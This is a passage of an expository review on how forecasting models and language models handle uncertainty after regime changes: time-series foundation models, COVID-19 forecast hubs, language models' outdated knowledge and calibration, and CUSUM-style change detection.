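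Still, the models probably could have done better. Intervals based only on past speeds at each sensor, with no forecasting model, covered about 82% of transitions under the same classification. This method's point forecasts had more than twice the models' average error in Los Angeles, but were almost as accurate as the models' forecasts in the Bay Area.

The 14-hour window may be part of the problem. At 6:45 a.m., it goes back only to 4:45 p.m. the day before, so it includes the evening rush but not the last morning rush. Chronos-2 had a similar gap in its history when it failed on Saturdays. Rush hours are regular events, not lasting regime changes, but these results show that a forecaster can understate the risk of even a regular event if its recent history contains no example of it.

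### When another series gives the warning

Many pretrained forecasters now accept related series alongside the one they predict, which could provide the advance warning that a series' own past cannot. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five models use these related series.

In one experiment, a brief pattern in one series, such as a spike, produced a response in a second series after a fixed delay. Each history contained nine examples, and Choi and colleagues measured how much of the next response appeared in the forecast. With no delay, Chronos-2 reproduced 47% of it and TimesFM-3 53%. With a delay of 64 steps, which put the signal well before the forecast began, both reproduced less than 1%. A simple regression fitted to the same histories reproduced 67%, so the histories contained enough information.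 The other three models reproduced less than 5% at either delay. All five models would therefore have made almost no use of an early warning in another series.

A second experiment tested what happens when a useful input fails. Electricity companies, for example, often forecast demand from predicted temperatures, so their models receive future values of a second series. Choi and colleagues simulated a second series that closely tracked the hidden state behind the target, then replaced its future values with an unrelated series that had the same variance and persistence. In a comparison case, they made the second series unrelated throughout the history as well. The future values were identical in both cases. The table shows the effect on the 80% intervals.

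| Model | Coverage: unreliable throughout | Coverage: unreliable only in the future | Width: unreliable throughout | Width: unreliable only in the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 79.0% | 45.2% | 2.52 | 1.88 |
| TimesFM-3 | 79.7% | 45.2% | 2.54 | 1.95 |
| TiRex-2 | 78.6% | 45.3% | 2.48 | 1.90 |
| t₀ | 80.1% | 54.3% | 2.58 | 2.14 |
| CITRAS-FM | 79.5% | 75.8% | 2.54 | 2.55 |

Four of the five models gave narrower intervals in the case where their forecasts were worse. They had narrowed their intervals because the second series had been reliable, and they did not widen them again when the relation broke. Their average errors were 42% to 60% larger than when they ignored the second series. CITRAS-FM largely avoided the problem because it relied less on the second series, but for the same reason it gained only about half as much as the others when that series was reliable.

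In this simulation, the inputs contained a clue that might have made a careful analyst suspicious. The second series normally moves by about 0.4 from one step to the next, but it typically jumps by 1.4 when the unrelated values begin. In about four cases out of ten, the jump is more than three times the normal step.

Choi and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to each history, and these failed in much the same way, with coverage of 45% and 48%. The models' formula for interval width does not include the second series' actual future values, so even an extreme value could not have widened the interval. The investors' Kalman filter has the same flaw. A pretrained network does not have to follow such a formula, but these four behaved as if they did.

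Users can cause a milder version of the problem. On three real tasks, Choi and colleagues had each model predict the second series and then gave it that prediction as if it were certain. Coverage fell for every model on every task. For wind power, TimesFM-3's average error fell by about 2%, but its intervals became 85% narrower and their coverage dropped from 71.8% to 25.5%. Users who check only the point forecasts would think the added prediction had helped. Supplying 100 possible paths instead of one restored coverage to 72.5%.

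### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Real epidemics provide a harder test, because new variants and changes in behaviour alter how a disease spreads. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates about 9.7 million of these forecasts, in which 24 teams predicted weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The teams could refit their models each week and read the news, so they did not depend on one frozen model.

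For nearly all the teams, coverage of the 95% intervals was highest in the quiet periods between waves. It fell below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. In November 2020, even the one-week-ahead intervals from the Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, covered fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last published set, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

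States share the same national waves, so a bad week across 50 states is much weaker evidence than 50 separate failures. As in the traffic study, researchers identified the growth phases afterwards. But the failures came in three separate waves, and the teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline, which is typical of forecasts that adjust too slowly.

The Hub's baseline predicted that cases would stay at their latest level and based its interval on past changes. It beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider intervals. One team, LNQ-ens1, had close to the stated coverage in every phase, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

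The ensemble took the median of the teams' predictions at each percentile, which also limited how much its intervals could widen. If three teams give intervals of 80 to 120, 180 to 220 and 280 to 320 cases, the ensemble's interval is 180 to 220, as narrow as each team's own. Averaging their probabilities instead would give an interval from about 80 to 320. The Hub's method discarded the kind of disagreement between forecasters that widens the averaged forecast in surveys of economists.

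Forecasts of deaths were generally better than forecasts of cases, and the ensemble's intervals for them had higher coverage. Most people who die of COVID-19 appear in the case counts first, which gave forecasters an early signal of deaths. To forecast cases, the teams could have used information such as internet searches or wastewater measurements, but Lopez and colleagues report only modest or mixed benefits from these sources.

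Human judgement has a mixed record in such periods. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found only one model whose 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes while US flu admissions rose rapidly and peaked in late 2022. That model was based on human judgement, though it did not qualify for the full-season comparison. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the 90% intervals from a crowd of human forecasters covered 69% of outcomes, the same share as those from a Forecast Hub ensemble.

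### Are pretrained forecasters blind to outside events?

In *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) call pretrained forecasters "critically blind to external interventions". They argue that series from finance, medicine and engineering have no common rules for a single model to learn. They also cite a mathematical bound showing that if the next value depends partly on an event absent from the history, any forecast that uses only the history has a minimum error, which grows with the size and variability of such events.

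The bound is consistent with the econometric theory of unpredictable shifts, but it applies to prediction error, not to the stated uncertainty. A forecast can be well calibrated even when its minimum error is large, as when forecasting the roll of a fair die.

Dai and colleagues go further and say that such a model is "confidently wrong" after a regime change, but their own reasoning does not quite support this. They note that a steady climb could be a share price starting to trend or a machine approaching a set level, and that a model trained on both should give some weight to each. A model that did this correctly would have a wider interval, because the interval would include both continuations.

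The experiments by Choi and colleagues support a narrower version of their claim. Like any other method, the pretrained forecasters could not react to a change that their inputs did not yet show, and four of the five tested were confidently wrong when an input failed without notice. But at least one of these models, TimesFM-3, adapted without retraining once its history included several observations from the new regime.

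The favourable calibration studies cannot rule out overconfidence just after a break, because breaks are rare. If one forecast in 100 comes just after a break and coverage for those forecasts falls from 90% to 9%, average coverage falls by only 0.8 points, far less than these models' ordinary calibration errors. Even in simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes on average at every series length, but between 58% and 92% in individual scenarios.

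### Testing by regime

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that benchmarks should report results by scenario instead of as one average. They point to the COVID-19 lockdowns, when errors in electricity demand forecasts grew to several times their usual size. During the February 2021 storm in Texas, record demand for heating coincided with frozen power plants and failing sensors. Many robustness tests add random noise to each reading, which cannot reproduce such a combination.

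Zhao and colleagues propose that testers take an ordinary series, add a defined failure, such as a rise in demand of a given size and duration combined with a given share of missing readings, and report the error for each setting. For regime change, a tester could vary the size of a shift and the number of observations since it happened, and record both the width and the coverage of the intervals. The width would show whether the intervals can serve as an alarm, and the coverage whether the forecasts have recovered. However, this approach tests only the failures that someone has thought of.

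Artificial failures also help because famous breaks may be in a pretrained forecaster's training data. TimesFM-3's training data includes Google searches up to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, so it contains traces of the pandemic. A good forecast for 2020 would therefore not show how the model handles a new shock. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count of 401 datasets used to test 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of those datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

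Dai and colleagues suggest measuring "time to recovery", the number of steps after a break until a model's error first returns to its earlier average. Under this definition, a single lucky outcome counts as recovery. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, a model that never adapts would still count as recovered after two or three observations on average, because noise often brings an outcome close to the old forecast. Averaging the errors over several steps would reduce this problem, but the intervals would still need a separate measure.

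Official rule changes are real breaks with known dates, and a tester can choose ones that took effect after a model's training ended. But some are too small to be informative. Li examined nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank, and restarting adaptive conformal inference on the announced date made a detectable difference in only one.

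## Do language models become less confident when the world has changed since training?

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its training cutoff, and its parameters usually stay fixed after training. A fact it learned may later stop being true, as when a state gets a new governor. A user may ask about something from after the cutoff, such as last month's inflation rate. A tool or rule may also change while the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions and seeing their results.

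A frozen model's confidence depends on its input, so if someone asks who the governor is in the same words before and after an election, its confidence will be the same. If the question mentions a later date, it differs from most of the training text, so the model's confidence could fall immediately. An agent's input includes its recent failures, just as a time-series forecaster's input includes recent sales, so the agent's confidence could fall after its first errors.

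### Word probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If the model gives "Tom" a probability of 0.9 and then "Wolf" 0.95, the answer "Tom Wolf" has a probability of 0.86. This measures how strongly the model favours that wording, and some of the probability goes to other wordings of the same answer, such as "Governor Wolf". According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), token probabilities are generally well calibrated before a text predictor is trained to be an assistant, but that training makes their calibration significantly worse.

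Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this agreement after grouping the answers by meaning. In the procedure that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes, the model gives five answers, a second model identifies which of them imply each other, and the entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If four answers name Wolf in different words and one names somebody else, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If all five name Wolf, it is zero.

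Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty, but *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that repeated sampling still misses errors a model makes every time. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* found an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The scores overlapped so much that the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

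Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, even when the provider hides the token probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which most stated percentages were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, so small changes in confidence may not change the stated percentage. A high percentage also doesn't show that the model knows the answer. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), fabricated answers had the highest stated confidence, averaging 84% before the model reasoned about the question and 76% afterwards.

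Training can improve these percentages, but perhaps not when the world has changed. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains they tracked how consistently the model chose the same answer, so they would probably miss errors the model makes consistently, as repeated sampling does.

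### A governor who has left office

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model with a cutoff of September 2022, who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro had succeeded in January 2023.

Suppose the training text contained 1,000 sentences that named the current governor, of which 990 named Wolf and ten, from older pages, named his predecessor. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives Wolf a probability of p and the predecessor 1 − p, the average penalty is

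−0.99 log p − 0.01 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.99. A model that has learned this text perfectly is therefore 99% sure of Wolf. If a user asks five times, there is a 95% chance that all five answers are Wolf. The 99% is well calibrated as a description of what people wrote before the cutoff, and Shapiro's inauguration does not change any of those sentences. More text from the same period would only make the estimate more precise.

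In this case, the model could have given a better answer from its training data. Wolf's second term was due to end in January 2023, he could not run for a third in a row, and the campaign to succeed him was well under way before the September 2022 cutoff. It was therefore almost certain that someone else would be governor in 2024. To infer this, the model had to combine the year in the question with the length of Wolf's term instead of completing a familiar phrase.

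### Can confidence pick out the facts that have changed?

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether low confidence identified facts that had changed since a model's training cutoff. They asked six models of up to nine billion parameters 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company. On questions about years after the cutoff, the average AUROC was 0.52 for token probability, 0.53 for token entropy and 0.54 for semantic entropy, where 0.5 is chance. Naming the year in the question apparently did not make the models less confident about the facts that had changed.

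A formula that ignores the model entirely did better. If the answer to a question changed ρ times a year before the cutoff, the probability that it has changed at least once in the t years since is

1 − e^(−ρt)

If a football club replaces its coach every two years on average, the formula gives a 78% chance that the coach has changed after three years. It takes the constant hazard rate from models of structural breaks and applies it to facts. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the 92% of questions whose answers had changed at least once before the cutoff.

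Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations to recognise changed facts, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts it had not seen. A frozen network cannot contain news from after its training, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change. If so, the models hold some of the information needed to anticipate a change but do not express it as lower confidence. Training the probe required a list of facts that had already changed, but the list did not have to cover every kind of fact. A probe trained on 17 kinds still averaged 0.82 on an eighteenth.

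Confidence was more useful for finding outdated answers than for finding changed facts. Elbadry and colleagues simulated checking the 20% of answers that each measure ranked as most suspect. First-token entropy found 45% of the outdated answers, compared with about 20% for random checks. The formula found 49% and the probe 63%. But models were very confident in some outdated answers. Among answers naming someone who had left the job even before the model's cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

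Many studies of confidence, such as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), leave out claims whose truth changes over time. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes questions with changing answers, but it accepts an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the training cutoff. A model that attached the same disclaimer to every answer would pass even if it could not identify which facts might have changed.

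An operator can detect the change from the probabilities the model gives to words in new text, rather than in its own answers. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a single word is one divided by the probability the model gave it. *TiC-LM* (2025) gives versions for whole pages, answers and proper nouns. A word given a 99% probability has a perplexity of 1.01, while one given 1% has a perplexity of 100. Recent newspapers that mention Governor Shapiro would therefore have unusually high perplexity. But perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the new text, so a high value doesn't show that the model has become less confident.

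### Questions about later dates

Models respond much more clearly when the question itself indicates a time after their training cutoff. *SEAT* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whom the American envoy Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on April 11, 2025. The model replied that it knew of no such meeting, described Witkoff as a real estate developer, and suggested that the user might have incorrect information. It was less confident, but it did not attribute its ignorance to the passage of time.

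Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The models picked each answer from several possible values and, in one version, also chose whether to claim to know it or admit to guessing. The researchers located each model's knowledge boundary, the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed well above chance. The table leaves out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Chance accuracy is about 27%.

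| Model | Said it did not know: before boundary | Said it did not know: after boundary | Correct: before boundary | Correct: after boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% | 83% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 78% | 51% | 29% |

Qian and colleagues defined the boundary in a way that guaranteed a fall in accuracy, but not a rise in how often models admitted ignorance. GPT-5 said it did not know the answer to about half of the questions before the boundary and all of them after it, a change an operator could hardly miss. These admissions were a much weaker guide to whether any single answer was right. Before the boundary, GPT-5 correctly gave 75% of the facts it said it did not know, including Intel's closing share price for January 2021.

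These admissions depend more on the date in the question than on what has happened. Each question names a month, so a model that has learned roughly when its training ended can disclaim knowledge of anything later, and it would do so even if inflation and share prices had stayed the same. Models also sometimes misplace that boundary. Llama's accuracy fell to about chance on questions about months after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know the answers up to early 2023, closer to its official cutoff of December 2023.

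*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) reports a broader test of 14 models, run in August 2026. Of its 3,000 questions, 750 concerned events after the models' cutoffs, and the rest concerned invented things, obscure facts and details missing from a document. GPT-4o mini declined or hedged least often, on 28% of questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku most often, on 86%, though human coders found that the automatic scoring understated how often models did so. The test had no matching questions from before the cutoffs, so it cannot show whether a cautious model recognized that a question concerned events after its cutoff or was cautious about everything.

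Stated percentages can also mislead when a model declines to answer. Şenol and colleagues told models to report 0% confidence after declining, but only 7% to 80% of refusals, depending on the model, came with a zero. Two models mostly gave varying values such as 95% or 98%, probably reflecting their confidence that declining was right. If such a model declines more questions after the world changes, its average stated confidence could rise.

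### Forecasts with probabilities

The answer to a forecasting question, such as whether two countries will agree to a ceasefire by a given date, is itself a probability. The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

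Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' average score (lower is better) was 0.11 on questions resolved before every model's cutoff and 0.24 on questions resolved after every cutoff. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were not much harder.

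The Brier score does not show whether confidence fell along with accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, as does one that is 87% confident and right 70% of the time. Individual answers suggest that confidence can fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratifications from its training data. It gave a 67% probability that any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, based on an average of one signing a month.

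Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, give more systematic evidence from 3,000 questions on Polymarket, a betting site. They split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of outcomes. Claude Opus separated likely from unlikely events less well on questions resolved from mid-2025 than on those resolved by the end of 2024 (resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034), but its probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely (reliability improved from 0.023 to 0.012).

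For a calibrated forecaster, resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities, so Opus was probably hedging more. The errors of the four Claude models tested also became more alike. Their average correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.75, as it would if all their forecasts had moved towards the same typical frequency. This evidence is indirect, and the comparison is cleaner for Opus than for the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because about 480 of the later questions resolved before Sonnet's cutoff.

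Language models may become less confident about events after their training cutoffs and still be overconfident. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from another market, Kalshi, all resolved after the cutoffs. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 82% and accuracy from 64% to 69%, so the models were overconfident by 5 to 16 percentage points. The test included no earlier questions for comparison, so it does not measure how much confidence had already fallen.

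One of Nel's most striking results, that GPT-5.2 was only 34% accurate when it stated a probability of at least 90%, is probably a mistake. The 34% comes from the calibration table, but the error rates in the same paper imply about 72%. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 went below 50% only once in 300 questions, so it seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, the 34% is the share of those events that happened, not the share GPT-5.2 predicted correctly.

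Several well-known tests measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether models become less confident. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) builds questions from daily news and finds that accuracy declined between January 2020 and December 2024. *Test of Time* (2025) finds no decline after the cutoff across eight models and 26 months when a language model writes the questions from research papers. Rewording questions from earlier tests also removed a previously reported decline. Confidence may be just as sensitive to wording, so comparing it before and after the cutoff requires questions written in the same way.

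### When the rules change during a task

An agent sees the results of its actions, so it can respond to a change without retraining. Like a statistical forecaster, it will respond faster if it gives more weight to recent results.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) changed the rules of an environment midway and checked whether agents worked out the new ones. Sometimes a new factor replaced an old one, and sometimes a factor's effect reversed. In 17.7% of episodes, the agents identified both replacements but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%. A reversal may be harder to spot because the agent has to work out the direction of the effect twice, and its first conclusion interferes with the second.

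Much of the difficulty seems to be noticing the change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested seven models as command-line agents. It kept the goal the same but altered the environment so that an assumption behind a successful run no longer held. Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so the loss was not simply due to an inability to cope with the new conditions.

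Agents may also collect too little evidence. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that agents reuse strategies that have worked before more often than people do. Failures will reveal a change that breaks the old strategy, but if that strategy still works, an agent that never experiments will not discover that a better one has become available. The benchmark also found the opposite weakness, that new layouts or characters could slow the agents' learning even when the rules had not changed.

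All these results measure behaviour. An agent that repeats an outdated command may be sure it will work, or may be unsure but have no better idea. Success rates don't distinguish these cases, so they don't show how many failures it takes before an agent's stated confidence falls.

### Giving the model a date

A model given today's date could work out how long ago its training ended and lower its confidence in facts that change often. It would also need an accurate estimate of its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models may give a cutoff that is too early while fabricating events from long after their real one.

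The most direct experiments with dates ask models to answer as if it were earlier, not later. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of the month before each fact, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek's share rose from 37% to 46%, also with no real change in accuracy. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap between the earlier and later questions. A date in the prompt can therefore change the confidence a model expresses without changing its accuracy. A model told that it is now 2026 might likewise add a general warning to its answers, which would be less useful than expressing doubt about the particular facts that have changed.

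### When search results contradict memory

Search results can supply the missing facts, and good ones improve accuracy and calibration. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models ten documents with each question. When none was relevant, calibration got worse, even though the models spread their confidence more widely. Replacing one document with a relevant one made the models very well calibrated.

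A relevant document can still be out of date. A 2022 article that names Wolf as governor clearly answers the question and matches what the model learned in training, so it would probably make the model more confident in the wrong answer. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found a related effect on 160 questions that needed three linked facts. Supplying one correct fact with retrieved passages made confident fabrication more common, while supplying the same fact without the passages made it slightly less common.

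Current search results will contradict a model's outdated memory, and the model has to choose between them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) studied a similar conflict by giving models advice that opposed their first answer. When the adviser was right 50% of the time, the models mostly changed their answer if their initial confidence was below 77% and mostly kept it if their confidence was higher. The threshold rose to 92% for advice that was right 60% of the time, and to 96% for advice that was right 70% of the time. With still more accurate advice, the models switched almost every time.

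With two possible answers, someone who is 80% sure should not give way to an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Below the threshold, the models were therefore too easily persuaded. Above it, they abruptly began to resist. If thousands of old pages repeat a fact, a model's confidence in it could easily exceed the threshold. The 99% confidence in Wolf would be above all three thresholds. A source that the model treats as highly reliable could still overcome that confidence, so it matters whether search results indicate their quality and date.

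A language model may stay confident even when a user tells it about a recent event. Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado had received the prize, about three months after she won it. The model made a false claim about recent events and then stood by it.

Some attempts to improve calibration could make this problem worse. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to rely on memory when retrieved passages contradict one another or the models' own knowledge, and to set their confidence accordingly. This protects against unreliable search results, but the paper acknowledges that the memory may be outdated. After a regime change, the first accurate reports will contradict what the model learned, and a model trained this way would disregard them.

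An operator could instead use the disagreement as an alarm. The model would answer a fixed set of questions from memory and again with fresh search results, and the operator would track how often the two answers differ. If that rate rises to, say, 8% from its usual 3%, something has probably changed, even if the model was equally sure of both sets of answers. A change in the search engine could produce the same rise, so someone would still have to read a sample of the conflicting answers.

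## How quickly do observed errors reveal the change?

A model's errors may reveal a regime change even when its uncertainty stays flat and the inputs look the same as before. Detecting the change this way requires enough observed outcomes to distinguish it from a run of bad luck. For example, if a language model's answers from memory start to disagree with search results 8% of the time instead of 3%, an operator needs about 230 answers to detect the change. This figure is calculated using a test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

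### Adding up the evidence

Page's CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running score W. Each observation x adds the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₀ is the density of x before the change and f₁ is its density afterwards. If the score falls below zero, it resets to zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log[f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)])

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

Suppose an operator records only whether each outcome falls outside a model's 90% interval, and wants to detect a rise in the share of misses from 10% to 30%. A miss adds log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to the score, and a hit adds log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. Before the change, the score falls by an average of 0.12 per observation, so it keeps returning to zero. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.15. With a threshold of 6.9, seven misses in a row would set off the alarm. Without the reset, 1,000 observations before the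 change would push the score down to about −116, and it would need about 750 observations after the change to get back to zero.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an approximation for the detection delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / D

D is the average amount each observation adds to the score after the change, before any reset. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, and measures how much information each observation carries about the change. If a normal variable's mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. The table allows one false alarm per 1,000 observations, so the numerator is log 1,000 = 6.9.

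| Change | D | Delay, observations | With daily data | With quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 55 | 8 weeks | 14 years |
| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 14 | 2 weeks | 3.5 years |
| Mean shifts by 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 days | 3 to 6 months |
| Interval misses rise from 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 45 | 6 weeks | 11 years |

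Recording only the misses discards most of the information in the errors. A shift of about 1.1 standard deviations would raise the miss rate from 10% to 30%, and a CUSUM that used the sizes and signs of the errors would detect it in about 11 observations, instead of 45 with misses alone.

The formula overestimates the delay. Its threshold of 6.9 gives only one false alarm in about 14,000 observations when the test is tuned to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. If the operator lowers the threshold until false alarms come once per 1,000 observations, the average delay falls to about 31 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation and 10 for a shift of one standard deviation. No other test can do much better. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer, and later work showed that a slight variant of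 CUSUM is exactly optimal.

However, chance can make a single delay much shorter or longer than the average. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot. The alarm comes 60 observations after the change, although the average delay for so small a shift would be more than 200 at the threshold they used. Halving the threshold would have sped up the alarm, but it would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112 in the same series.

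The optimality results assume that the operator knows the size of the shift. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor guess can make the test much less sensitive. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of three standard deviations would take more than 100 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 31 for one tuned to the smaller shift. The opposite mistake causes less delay, since a test tuned to the small shift would still detect the large one in three or four observations. Tuning the test to the smallest shift that matters is therefore safer. Lorden's extension of the method does better by testing for every shift above a chosen minimum and using the highest score.

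### Waiting for the outcomes

One false alarm per 1,000 observations means one every 250 years with quarterly data, which is far stricter than anyone needs. Allowing more frequent false alarms shortens the delay less than proportionally, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the time between them. With a false alarm every 20 years, the formula still gives a delay of nearly nine years for a shift of half a standard deviation and just over two years for a full one. Even the shorter delay is longer than the whole 2007–09 recession. Detection takes longer still with long-range forecasts, because successive forecasts cover some of the same years and their errors therefore provide fewer independent observations.

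A large bank, by contrast, can make enough loans quickly but must wait to see which ones default. If its default rate rises from 2% to 6%, the formula gives about 260 loans, which it might make in a day. If the bank counts defaults over the first two years of each loan, as Rajan and colleagues did, nearly all of the delay is the wait for those two years to pass. It can shorten the wait by counting missed payments in the first few months, provided that these respond to the same change. The wait also depends on what has changed. If employers start cutting jobs, loans that the bank made a year ago will go bad too, and the first signs will arrive within months. But if lenders have stopped checking incomes, only the new loans are affected, and the bank has to wait for those to show problems.

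Detecting small changes requires far more data. The low-score Fannie Mae borrowers defaulted at a rate of 2.77%, but the older model had predicted 2.4%. A CUSUM would need about 25,000 loans to detect that difference.

### Tests on a finished sample

Economists usually look for breaks in data they already have. The Chow test, from 1960, splits a sample at a date the researcher chooses and checks whether the same regression fits both parts. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, point out that when the researcher picks the date of a historical event, such as the arrival of a new central bank chair, a significant result may reflect a break at some other date.

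Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method tests for breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, it tries every way of dividing the sample, computes a test statistic for each division and keeps the largest. Searching over dates makes large values more likely by chance, so the critical values are higher than for a single known date. The researcher first tests no breaks against one or more, then one against two, and so on until a test finds no further break. For a search of up to five breaks, Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% significance level at each step, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding to about 5%. They also recommend computing the critical values by simulation, because the standard ones assume that the data's variance changes only if the regression does, and the variance of US growth and inflation fell after 1984.

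These tests are poorly suited to detecting a recent break. Each regime must usually contain at least 15% of the sample, so with 65 years of quarterly data, they cannot identify a break in the last ten years.

Rerunning an ordinary test whenever new data arrive raises the risk of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Successive tests on a growing sample share most of their data, so the risk builds up more slowly, but it keeps growing. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated this with a standard confidence bound set to fail 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when checked once, but quickly exceeded it when checked after every new observation.

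In 1996 the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed tests designed for monitoring. The analyst fits a model to m past observations and then adds up its errors on new data. An alarm follows if the sum crosses a boundary that rises over time, fast enough to keep the chance of ever crossing it by luck at, say, 5%. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) describes a family of such boundaries, of which the simplest, after k new observations, is

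c × √m × (1 + k/m)

in units of the errors' standard deviation. For a 5% false-alarm probability, c is about 2.24. With m = 100 and a shift of one standard deviation at the start of monitoring, the sum crosses the boundary after about 29 observations. If the same shift comes 200 observations later, the boundary has risen in the meantime and the delay grows to about 87. The paper therefore replaces the plain sum with Page's version, which measures how far the sum has risen above its lowest point. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) finds that this makes the delay less sensitive to the date and size of the change.

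### Betting that something has changed

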